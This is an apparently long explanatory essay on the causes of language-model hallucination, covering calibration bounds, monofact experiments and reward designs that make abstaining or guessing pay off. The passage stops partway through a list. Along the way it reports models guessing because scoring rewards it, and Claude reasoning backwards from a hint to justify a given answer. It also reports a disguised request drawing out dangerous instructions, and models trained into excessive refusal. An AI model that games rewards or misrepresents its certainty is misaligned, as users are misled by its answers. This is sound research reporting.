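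The constants that the researchers used to rescale confidence give a rough idea of how much sampling would matter. A choice that looks close after rescaling can be nearly certain when the model samples at T = 1. For GPT-4o the constant was 4.1. If abstention has twice the rescaled probability of the best answer, the original odds are 2 to the power of 4.1, or about 17 to 1, so sampling would produce that answer about once for every 17 abstentions. If abstention has three times the rescaled probability, the odds are about 90 to 1. For DeepSeek, whose constant was 29.3, a ratio of just 1.2 gives odds of about 200 to 1.

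Sampling does matter for some questions. For the low-lead questions that the researchers used when steering Gemma, the average rescaled probability was 0.29 for the best answer and 0.27 for abstention. With Gemma's constant of 5.1, these averages correspond to roughly 59 answers for every 41 abstentions at T = 1.

### After a false start

A single unlucky draw can affect a whole response, because the model computes each later token from the text so far. Suppose a model abstains in 90% of samples but starts the other 10% with "She was born on". In those samples, the next token has to continue a sentence that calls for a date. Anthropic found that many features push Claude to finish a sentence grammatically and coherently, even when other features indicate that it should refuse. In one test, a disguised request got the model to start giving dangerous instructions. It refused only after finishing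 its first sentence, when it could begin a new one with a refusal.

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Muru Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions such as whether a given number is prime. The models tended to answer yes or no first and justify the answer afterwards. After a wrong answer, they often supported it with another false claim, such as an incorrect factorization. When shown these claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of them as wrong and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models could recognize most of these errors, but their first word had already committed them to a conclusion. Sampling randomness does not explain the wrong first answers, since the main experiments used greedy decoding and higher temperatures gave similar error rates.

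Current reasoning models have more chances to recover because they can write down a candidate answer, check it and abandon it before the user sees a reply. If 10% of chains of thought start with a false answer and the model catches 40% of those, 6% of its replies are still hallucinations. The check is itself uncertain, and the text being checked already contains the false answer. Models that commit to an answer early in a chain often spend the rest of it rationalizing that answer, and this pattern predicts flawed reasoning. In an extreme case observed by Anthropic, Claude was given a hint about the answer to a hard calculation and sometimes worked backwards to find intermediate steps that would lead to that answer.

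### Misjudgement, caution and chance

GPT-4o answered 13.4% of all questions incorrectly in the second phase. On each of those questions, a false option had a higher probability than abstention, so v was negative when it should have been positive. Random sampling caused neither these errors nor the false completions that Cheang and colleagues collected with greedy decoding, although those completions came from sentence prompts that did not offer abstention.

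A negative v can arise in two ways. The model may misjudge what it knows, as when a false association produces the same internal state as a real memory. Or it may have low confidence and answer anyway, because its threshold for answering is low. Gemma's indifference point of 38% suggests that many of its errors are of the second kind. Better self-knowledge would not prevent these errors unless the model also became more cautious.

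In a soft decision, v is positive but small, so the model favors abstention but sampling at T = 1 sometimes selects the false answer. Such cases would be among the 56.6% of questions on which GPT-4o abstained. Sampling would turn some of those abstentions into false answers and some of the greedy errors into abstentions. Counting either kind of change would require sampling the same question repeatedly, which Kumaran and colleagues did not do in the abstention phases.

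## Why base models give probability to false answers

The sampling argument assumes that a model gives false answers some probability before any anti-hallucination training. This is trivially true because softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so the argument depends on how much probability false answers get. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) derives a lower limit on that probability for base models. The limit depends on how often facts repeat in the training text, and it holds even if the text contains no errors.

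One of their examples is an invented post about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that predicts text should give "sandwich" a high probability after "tuna", because people often write such posts. But if a model writes a post like this from scratch, the post is almost certainly false, since very few combinations of person, food, place and day match a real lunch. Pretraining rewards good prediction, and a model that predicts such posts well will also generate false ones.

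### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala's result concerns arbitrary facts, which do not follow from any rule. A model cannot work out what a stranger ate, but it can learn to compare numbers and then judge correctly that 572 is less than 120,523, even if it has never seen that pair. They assume that the model writes without a prompt, that each training document contains at most one arbitrary fact, and that false statements vastly outnumber true ones. They also assume that, given only the training text, all the statements missing from it are equally likely to be true.

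Suppose a training set contains 1,000 posts about lunches, and 500 of them describe a lunch that no other post mentions. About half of further posts from the same source will describe lunches that are not in the training set. This follows from an estimate, going back to Alan Turing, that the share of a sample made up of items seen exactly once approximates the probability that the next item is new. A model that matches its source must therefore describe a new lunch in about half of its posts. The training set doesn't show which new lunches happened, and nearly all the possible ones did not, so about half of the model's posts are false.

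Facts that occur exactly once in the training data are known as monofacts. With a probability of at least 99% over training sets of n documents,

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

The hallucination rate here is the share of the model's generated statements that are false. In a calibrated model, the statements it generates with a given probability occur in the source with that same probability, on average. The miscalibration term measures how far the model departs from this. The next term is tiny when false statements greatly outnumber true ones, and the last term is 0.7 percentage points for a million documents.

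No one could prove a much higher lower bound on the hallucination rate under these assumptions. Kalai and Vempala describe a nearly calibrated model that memorizes every training fact and picks a random unseen statement only as often as the monofact rate requires. Its hallucination rate does not exceed the monofact rate, though it would otherwise be a poor language model.

### Generating and classifying

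*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends the result to models that respond to prompts and can say "I don't know". The paper proves that generating valid text is at least as hard as recognizing it. The researchers also wrote a version for *Nature*, titled *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*.

In the is-it-valid problem, a classifier has to label statements as valid or as errors. Half of the test statements come from the training distribution, which by assumption contains only valid ones. The other half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can act as the classifier: it labels a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem, in its version without prompts, is

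err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a response drawn from the model is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test statements that the classifier mislabels.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid responses divided by the number of errors. With prompts, it becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of errors.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It compares how often training text and the model's own output exceed the 1/|E| threshold.

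Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model produced outputs with probabilities above the threshold more often than they occur in the training text, scaling down those probabilities by a common factor would reduce the next-token loss. If training has reached a local optimum, no such improvement remains.

The proof adds up the two kinds of mistake that the classifier can make:

1. It may label an error as valid. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates this one with a probability above 1/|E|. Errors above the threshold therefore contribute at least twice as much to err as they do to err_iiv.
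2. It may label a valid statement as an error. Valid statements make up half of the test, so twice the rate of this mistake equals the share of training text below the threshold.
3. The model's own output falls below the threshold about as often as training text does, with a difference of at most δ.
4. Valid statements can account for only a little of that low-probability output. There are |V| of them, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, which makes |V|/|E| in total. The rest must be errors.

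Suppose a model must guess the birthday of someone it has never encountered and spreads its guesses evenly over 365 days. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date an error and is wrong on half of the test. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

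### The singleton rate

For arbitrary facts, the researchers replace err_iiv with something that one can count. A singleton is a prompt that the training data answers exactly once, ignoring any "I don't know" responses. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

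where min|E_c| is the smallest number of possible errors for any prompt, or 364 for birthdays. The 2 stands for the two valid responses, the correct date and "I don't know".

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. With a billion training examples, the formula gives a minimum of about 19%, minus δ. With a million, the sampling error term alone is almost 12 percentage points, which lowers the guaranteed minimum to about 8%.

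The errors concern people whose birthdays never appeared in training. The proof uses singletons only to estimate how often such people will come up, and the model need not make errors on the singletons, because it can memorize them. For people whose birthdays never appeared, the proof treats the correct date as if someone had picked it at random after training ended. This doesn't affect the result, because the model never saw the date, and it shows that no learning method could do better than chance.

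The formula also counts mentions, not people. Suppose a data set has 100 mentions of birthdays, of which 80 concern ten celebrities and 20 concern 20 people who each appear once. The singleton rate is 20%, although two thirds of the people are singletons. The error rate likewise applies when users ask about people in the same proportions as they appear in the training data. A user who asks only about obscure people should expect a much higher rate.

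### Why the bound applies to sampling at temperature 1

In the theorem, err is the probability that a response drawn from the model's own distribution is false. Drawing from that distribution means sampling at temperature 1 with no cut-off. Greedy decoding instead puts all the probability on a single response, and the resulting distribution may be far from calibrated.

Suppose every training example asks about a different person's birthday, and the text gives the date 70% of the time and "I don't know" the other 30%. The singleton rate is 70%. When asked about a new person at T = 1, a calibrated model abstains in 30% of samples and spreads the other 70% over all the dates, at about 0.2% each, so almost 70% of its responses are hallucinations. If the software instead picks the most probable complete response, the answer is always "I don't know" and the model never hallucinates. The theorem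 still holds, because δ has risen from zero to 70%, the difference between the model's new abstention rate of 100% and the training text's 30%. Subtracting δ from the singleton rate leaves no guaranteed errors.

In this example, abstention is the most probable complete response whenever its probability is above 1 in 366. Each false answer about an arbitrary fact therefore has a low probability, even when false answers together have most of the probability. Greedy decoding can still produce a date if many dates begin with the same words. A real base model may also give abstention very little probability, because people seldom write that they don't know a stranger's birthday.

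Post-training changes the distribution as well. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that a model looked badly miscalibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on several tasks, so the training had acted roughly like a lower temperature. With two possible answers, a temperature of 2.5 turns a probability of 90% into 71%. The paper warns that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could fix.

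*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts that a model will give calibrated answers after pretraining if it can tell from the question alone how likely it is to give each answer. It makes the same prediction for fine-tuning on demonstrations, which uses the same next-token penalty, but gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning. It also predicts that chain-of-thought reasoning can break calibration.

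The theorem therefore explains where false answers come from, but it does not prove that they must persist after post-training. A post-trained model with a large δ could have an error rate of zero without contradicting the theorem. Whether real training gets close to zero errors depends on how the updates change the probabilities and on whether the scoring rewards guesses.

### Could a model always abstain?

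The theorem allows a model to avoid all errors by answering every question with "I don't know", so it doesn't prove that every model must hallucinate. But such a model predicts text very poorly, and its δ is large because the training text usually gives an answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a more useful exception, a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which abstains on everything else. OpenAI's summary of the research, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, lists the inevitability of hallucination among common misconceptions because models can abstain.

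Giving up calibration does not by itself solve the problem. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, drop the calibration requirement and ask only how much probability a model gives to statements absent from its training data. They keep Kalai and Vempala's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If at most 1,000 of a million unseen statements are true, on average at least 99.9% of the probability the model gives to unseen statements goes to false ones.

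A model can spread this probability over many unseen statements, nearly all of which are false, as when it samples at T = 1 from a broad set of dates. It can also concentrate the probability on one statement, but it has no basis for choosing the right one. Greedy decoding concentrates it this way, and if it selects a date instead of an abstention, it repeats the same error rather than producing varied ones. Under these assumptions, a model can avoid hallucination completely only by never producing an unseen statement. Abstaining does not count as producing one if "I don't know" is in the training data.

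The assumption about unseen statements is the weakest part of this work. Many real facts are partly predictable, and a model that has learned someone's habits can make a good guess about their lunch. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) adds a set of plausible candidates, each with a reasonable chance of being true. If a model's guesses from this set are true half the time, it makes one discovery for every hallucination. A better-informed model makes more discoveries per hallucination, but it still produces some falsehoods.

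### Experiments with monofacts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often facts repeated in the training data. They began with bigram models, which generate each item based only on the one before it. The data were film records, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They repeated each record a random number of times, drew 10,000 records to train each model, and had it generate 10,000 new ones.

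As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly, from about 0 to about 50%. The bound permits a false share this far below the monofact rate because miscalibration also increased. The exact relationship varied so much between models and data sets that Miao and Kearns treat the theory as a qualitative guide.

The number of different records is also a confounding factor, because a training set of fixed size contains fewer of them when records repeat more often. A bigram model hallucinates by splicing records together, for example by joining one film's actor to another film's director, so fewer records give it fewer opportunities to hallucinate.

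In the second part of the study, Miao and Kearns fine-tuned two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, which are older and much smaller than today's assistants. They generated 10,000 fictional biographies, each with seven attributes such as birth date, college and employer, and produced training sets with monofact rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower monofact rates again led to fewer hallucinations, and also to faster learning.

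Miao and Kearns then deliberately made the models less calibrated while keeping the monofact rate fixed. In the last stage of training, they gave a random 5% of the biographies ten times the usual weight. With a monofact rate of about 28%, the smaller T5 model's hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Its accuracy when asked for specific facts stayed about the same, though it would have kept improving slowly under ordinary training. They think the extra weight concentrated probability on confident outputs, so the model sampled less often from the uncertain remainder, much as it would at a lower temperature.

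Extra weight late in training increased hallucinations in the two GPT-2 models, but adding it at the start reduced them by 8 to 10%. Both results are compatible with the theory, since miscalibration lowers the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate without forcing a model to reach it. The models wrote freely in these tests, so the results do not show how well they could have learned to abstain.

Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. The training sets were equal in size but had monofact rates from 0 to 100%, where a monofact was a combination of chemical elements that appeared in only one training example. The researchers drew 16 answers per question at T = 1 with no cut-off. On held-out materials from the same database, a higher monofact rate led to more correct new formulas and also more false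 ones.

In a separate test they held the number of different element combinations at 5,000, which removes the confounding factor in the film experiment. Discoveries still increased with the monofact rate, although they did not report hallucinations for this test. When they trained on the second-stage data three or five times instead of once, calibration error grew with the monofact rate and the increase in discoveries disappeared. Calibration therefore seems to matter in roughly the way the theory predicts.

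### Errors about well-documented facts

Language models are known for inventing references to books and articles, but monofacts do not explain this well. A published work usually appears many times in a large training set. Even a paper that nobody cites may be listed on its author's CV, on a university page and in several indexes. The monofact rate for references should therefore be low, and Kalai and Vempala conclude that calibration gives no statistical reason for a model to invent references. They suggest limited capacity as a possible cause, since a network has to store many other facts in the same parameters.

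*Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes such failures more generally to poor models, which either cannot represent the pattern or have not fitted it well. If even the best classifier of a given type mislabels many statements, a language model of that type must generate many errors. One of the paper's examples is an old kind of model that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", using either "her mind" or "his mind". When it chooses between them, it sees only "out of", so it gives the same probabilities in both cases. If the two sentences are equally common, it is wrong half the time at every temperature, including under greedy decoding.

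False statements in the training text are another source of error. A base model learns common misconceptions, and if a misconception appears more often than the truth, it can become the most probable answer. Lowering the temperature then makes the model give that answer more often.

Two tests of the chat model DeepSeek-V3 show how different these errors can look. When asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with instructions to answer only if it knew, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it always answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before it answers, spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

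## When training and scoring reward a guess

A model can also invent an answer because guessing has earned higher scores than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares such a model to a student who guesses on a hard exam question.

### The penalty at which abstaining pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for an error. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

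p − λ(1 − p)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is the better choice only if this is positive, which means

p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a model should answer only if its answer is more likely right than wrong. The threshold rises to 75% with λ = 3 and 90% with λ = 9. With λ = 0 it is zero, because a guess can win a point but never lose one. A model that guesses the birthdays of 1,000 strangers gets about 3 right and makes about 997 false statements. It still outscores a model that always abstains if λ = 0, but with λ = 1 it finishes about 995 points behind.

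On any other scale, what matters is how far abstention sits between an error and a correct answer. If the three outcomes earn R_wrong, R_abstain and R_correct, the threshold is

(R_abstain − R_wrong) / (R_correct − R_wrong)

Subtracting a point for each error therefore does nothing to discourage guessing if abstaining loses the same point.

### Benchmarks that count abstention as failure

Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, surveyed popular benchmarks for their *Nature* article and found that the vast majority grade each response as right or wrong and count an abstention as wrong, so λ is zero. On SimpleQA, the set of difficult factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.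 If each error lost a point, o4-mini would average below −0.5 per question, while a model that always abstained would score zero.

In its summary of the research, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, OpenAI accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. It proposes an indirect link, in which developers use scores to choose data, architectures and training methods. A method that turns many errors into abstentions looks worse to them if it also loses a few correct answers, as happened when the researchers had models abstain whenever two of their own samples disagreed. This explanation is plausible, but the survey covers only how benchmarks are scored, not how far any company's training followed them. GPT-5-mini's abstentions also show that a company can release a more cautious model anyway.

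The researchers propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. For example, a prompt might specify that correct answers earn 1 point and errors lose 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. The appropriate penalty depends on the use, since a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. Stating the penalty lets the test measure whether a model can adjust to it, rather than taking points off a model just for assuming the wrong level of caution. When there is no penalty for errors, the prompt can include a request for a best guess.

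They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using rules equivalent to λ = 0, 1, 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose. But at λ = 3 and λ = 9, all four had negative scores, so each would have done better by always abstaining. A negative score at λ = 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right. The models therefore still answered too often, even though they knew the penalty. They may have overestimated their chances of being right, or they may have kept a habit of answering that earlier training had rewarded. The scores alone don't show which.

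### How a reward moves the odds of abstaining

Training experiments test the incentive more directly, because researchers can change the reward and keep everything else the same. Most recent ones use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model samples several responses to the same question. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

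If a group of eight responses contains one correct answer, three abstentions and four false answers, a binary reward gives the correct answer +1 and the other seven responses −1. A three-way reward gives the abstentions 0 instead.

| Response | Binary reward | Advantage | Three-way reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 | +2.65 | +1 | +1.98 |
| Abstention | −1 | −0.38 | 0 | +0.54 |
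| False answer | −1 | −0.38 | −1 | −0.90 |

Under the binary reward, the update makes abstention less likely whenever the group contains a correct answer. When the group contains none, every response has the same reward and the update changes nothing. The binary reward therefore never directly makes abstention more likely. The three-way reward does so whenever false answers outnumber correct ones. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that this reward sets a fixed threshold of 50%, the same as λ = 1 in the formula above.

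### Binary and three-way rewards compared

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2026) trained models with both rewards on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. *KARL* (Gao, Huang et al., 2026) ran a similar comparison on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and added a reward of its own. Both studies sampled at T = 1 during training and used greedy decoding in the final tests, and the prompt allowed the models to abstain. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answering from memory.

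| Study and test questions | Reward | Correct | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, CRAG | Before training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| | Binary | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| | Three-way | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |
| Gao and colleagues, Natural Questions | Before training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| | Binary | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| | Three-way | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| | KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

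The binary reward eliminated abstention in both studies. It raised the share of false answers by about 13 percentage points on CRAG but lowered it by about 12 points on Natural Questions, because correct answers there rose by almost 18 points. Rewarding guesses can thus reduce hallucinations if the guesses improve enough, but the model then gives a false answer to every question it fails to answer correctly.

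The three-way reward left 16.3% of responses false on CRAG and 11.5% on Natural Questions. The share of correct answers was 1.4 points lower than the untrained model's on CRAG and 3.8 points lower on Natural Questions. It was also 4.1 and 21.4 points lower than with the binary reward, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would choose the binary reward both times. Gao and colleagues found a much larger drop from the untrained model for a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On Natural Questions, the three-way reward reduced its false answers from 44.5% to 5.1%, but its correct answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%.

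The three-way reward had a smaller drawback when the model could look things up. With web pages to consult, Wei and colleagues' Llama model went from 48.8% to 56.6% correct on CRAG under this reward, while false answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%. When they repeated this with five models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, false answers fell from 27–45% of the questions to 16–22%.

Ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations can also teach a model to guess. Wei and colleagues trained Llama to reproduce the correct answers to CRAG questions, including questions it could not already answer. The demonstrations never included an abstention, and the training used no reward. Afterward, Llama stopped abstaining and, when answering from memory, gave false answers to 71.1% of the questions.

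### A reward that depends on the group

KARL is designed to keep the correct answers that the three-way reward loses. If at least one of the eight sampled responses is correct, correct answers receive +1, while abstentions and errors both receive −1. If none is correct, abstentions receive +1 and errors −1. This discourages the model from abstaining on any question it can sometimes answer correctly.

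This sets a fairly low threshold for answering. Suppose the other seven responses all attempt an answer, and every attempt has the same independent chance p of being right. Answering then has an expected reward of 2p − 1. Abstaining earns +1 only if the other seven are all wrong, so its expected reward is 2(1 − p)⁷ − 1. Answering is better when p > (1 − p)⁷, which is true when p is above about 20%. We would therefore expect more correct answers and more false ones than with the three-way reward, and the table shows both.

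The reward accounts for only part of the difference, however. KARL also has a first stage in which half of the training questions use a plain binary reward. Without that stage, Llama got 36.0% right and 14.0% wrong on Natural Questions, close to the results of the three-way reward. Most of the extra correct answers therefore came from rewarded guessing early in training. When Gao and colleagues used the binary reward for all of the first stage, the model stopped abstaining. The second stage rewarded abstention, but the model never sampled any abstentions to reinforce, and 44.5% of its final responses were false.

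A reward designed to encourage abstention can still teach guessing if the training questions are too easy. With questions that Llama already answered correctly about 90% of the time, nearly every group contained a correct answer, so KARL nearly always penalized abstention. The resulting model abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and gave false answers to 51.0%.

### Full credit for saying "I don't know"

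In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave a response a reward of 1 if a checking model found no contradiction between it and a set of retrieved web documents, and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns as much as a correct answer. In the threshold formula, R_abstain equals R_correct and the threshold is 100%, so on this reward alone, a model should answer only when it is certain.

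A KL penalty, a training term that discourages a model from moving far from its starting version, counteracts this pressure. Chen and colleagues argue that the easiest way for the model to earn more reward with little change is to keep its reliable answers and abstain on the rest. They call the method Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR) and tested it on Qwen3-8B, which reasons before it answers. PopQA asks about people and things of varying popularity, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

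| Qwen3-8B | Correct | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | about 20% | 71.2% | about 8% |
| PopQA, after | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% |
| GPQA, before | about 49% | 50.0% | about 1% |
| GPQA, after | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% |

The training lowered the share of correct answers by about 2 points on PopQA and 5 on GPQA. When Chen and colleagues told the trained model to give its best guess every time, it was as accurate as before on both tests, so it still knew the answers, and training had changed when it chose to give them. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

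Rewards for general quality may also encourage guessing, though less obviously. For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained the same model to get high ratings from another language model, which scored responses from 0 to 10. In long texts, the share of false claims rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, a factual error lowered a response's score by only 0.1 points. An invented detail that makes a text look complete can easily raise the score by more than that.

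### Turning the threshold up

If models guess because it pays, a higher reward for abstaining should produce fewer false answers. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tested this on MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams with four options, to which they added "I don't know". Correct answers earned +1 and errors −1, and the researchers varied the reward for abstaining. For Qwen-3-4B-Instruct the results were:

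| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

At a reward of −0.5 the threshold is 25%, which is also the chance that a blind guess among four options is right. Abstaining therefore never has a higher expected reward than guessing, and the model never abstained. The test had only about 100 questions, so each percentage could be off by as much as 10 points, but the abstention rate moved in the predicted direction at every step. A smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct, was much more sensitive to the reward, going from no abstentions at −0.5 to abstaining on every question at 0.3.

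The number of correct answers lost depends on how well the reward for abstaining fits each question. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model that searches Wikipedia before it answers. With a fixed reward of 0.2 for abstaining, it got 48.8% of the questions right. When they instead based the reward on how often an earlier version of the model had answered each question correctly, a new model got 52.9% right. Both models gave false answers to roughly 27% or 28% of the questions.

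### What training on reasoning tasks does

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and other reasoning tasks commonly uses a binary reward and problems that all have an answer, so abstaining never earns a reward. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) tested models on mathematical problems that could not be solved with the information given. It found that standard training of this kind could reduce models' abstention rate by more than 80%. AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets that include unanswerable questions, showed that fine-tuning for reasoning weakened abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science.

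Training can reduce abstention even on subjects it didn't cover. Gao and colleagues trained models only on factual questions and tested them on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. With the binary reward, Qwen2.5-7B's abstention rate on those tasks fell from 5.8% to 0.1%. Correct answers rose by 4 points, but false answers also rose, from 26.7% to 28.4%, because the model answered nearly everything. If guessing rewarded on factual questions carries over to reasoning, guessing rewarded in mathematics could plausibly carry over to factual questions.

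Song, Shi and Zhao largely restored abstention by making 10% of the training problems unanswerable. Zhang and colleagues found this remedy much less predictable when training models to search. They made 30% of the questions unanswerable and kept the reward binary. A model trained from scratch on this mixture became far too cautious, abstaining on 52.2% of ordinary benchmark questions, and its accuracy fell from 47.2% to 30.5%. The mixture had almost no effect on another model, which had first learned to search from a stronger model's demonstrations and abstained on only 1.8% of the questions.

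More recent models still answer many questions that they should decline. Pan and colleagues tested three of them on parts of AbstentionBench and measured the share of unanswerable questions on which each abstained:

| Type of question | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems with missing information | 62.3% | 67.9% | 62.3% |
| Questions with a false premise | 55.6% | 59.3% | 66.7% |
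| Questions that need up-to-date information | 73.2% | 35.7% | 19.6% |

These percentages are consistent with samples of only about 25 to 60 unanswerable questions of each type, and another language model graded the answers. There is also no version of each model without reasoning training for comparison, so the results show that the weakness persists but not what causes it. But reasoning does not rule out abstention. After training with the three-way reward, Qwen3-8B abstained on 97.5% of the math problems with missing information and correctly answered 98.3% of the answerable ones.

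### Guesses that survive at every temperature

Lowering the temperature helps only where abstention is already more likely than the false answer, and rewarding guesses can make the false answer the more likely of the two. Suppose a model abstains on a question in 70% of samples at T = 1 and otherwise gives one false answer. If binary rewards reduce its abstention rate to 20%, greedy decoding switches from always abstaining to always giving the false answer, and no temperature makes abstention more likely than the false answer.

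The experiments on Natural Questions are good evidence that this happens. The binary-trained Llama model gave false answers to 43.7% of the questions under greedy decoding, without writing out any reasoning first, so neither random sampling nor an unlucky chain of thought caused these errors. The same is true of the 11.5% that remained after three-way training and the 16.7% that remained after KARL. The CRAG results also come from greedy decoding, but there the model reasoned first, so some of its false answers may have come from a chain of thought that most samples would not have followed.

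Some of the remaining errors come from guessing that is still rewarded. With a threshold of 50%, a model that is 70% sure should answer, and it will be wrong 30% of the time. Wei and colleagues selected difficult CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, and the model trained with the three-way reward still gave false answers to 15.5% of them. This result is harder to interpret as a sign of poor self-knowledge because a selection of failed questions will also contain reasonable guesses that happened to be wrong.

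Binary RAR never rewards a guess more than an abstention, so the reward alone cannot explain the errors that remain after training. On PopQA, 26.8% of the trained Qwen3-8B's responses were false, or about 60% of the responses in which it gave an answer. The KL penalty could have preserved some of these errors, and the model may have treated others as correct.

Changing the threshold helps separate guesses that a model can withhold from errors it fails to recognize. On CRAG with web pages, Wei and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5, which raises the threshold from 25% to 75%. False answers fell by about two fifths, from 26.9% to 15.8% of responses, while correct answers fell by 7 percentage points. At the 75% threshold, 76% of the answers the model gave were right. If it had judged its chances well and followed the reward, that share would have been well above 75%,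 because even its least certain answers would have been right about 75% of the time. Some of the remaining false answers were therefore probably ones where abstaining had a higher expected reward.

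## Why the right reward still leaves some false answers

A reward that favours guessing will preserve some guesses. According to the sampling argument, even training that favours abstention on every question the model cannot answer usually stops while false answers still have a noticeable probability. Whether this is true depends on how updates change the probabilities, which differs between supervised training, where the model learns to reproduce demonstrations, and reinforcement learning.

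### Demonstrations that disagree

Supervised training uses the same next-token penalty as pretraining, so it too pulls the model towards the frequencies in its data. Suppose that a model cannot tell the obscure questions in its training set apart. For 95% of them the demonstration is "I don't know", and for the other 5% it is an answer. If the model abstains with probability p, its average penalty for this choice is

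−0.95 ln p − 0.05 ln(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.95. The trained model therefore answers obscure questions in one sample out of 20, and nearly all of these answers are false, because it has learned how often such questions get an answer but not what the answers are. Longer training on similar data will not remove the 5%, since this is the best solution to the problem the developer set.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024). Before fine-tuning, they measured how unfamiliar each question was to the model. In one of their multiple-choice training sets, the correct answers were spread evenly over A to D for familiar questions, while for unfamiliar questions they were half B and half C. As the test questions became less familiar, the fine-tuned model's probabilities moved towards half B and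 half C.

They found the same pattern with abstention on trivia questions. One training set gave "I don't know" as the response to unfamiliar questions, and the resulting model abstained more as questions became less familiar. Another set had just as many "I don't know" responses, but on randomly chosen questions, and the model trained on it abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. The number of abstentions in the data therefore matters less than whether they are on questions unfamiliar to the model, and a developer has to identify those questions for each model.

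### How Llama 3 learned to refuse

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, describes a procedure for finding them. It follows the principle that post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" and not try to add knowledge. The procedure has six steps:

1. Take a passage from the pretraining text.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about the passage.
3. Sample several answers to the question from Llama 3.
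4. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is correct, using the passage as the reference.
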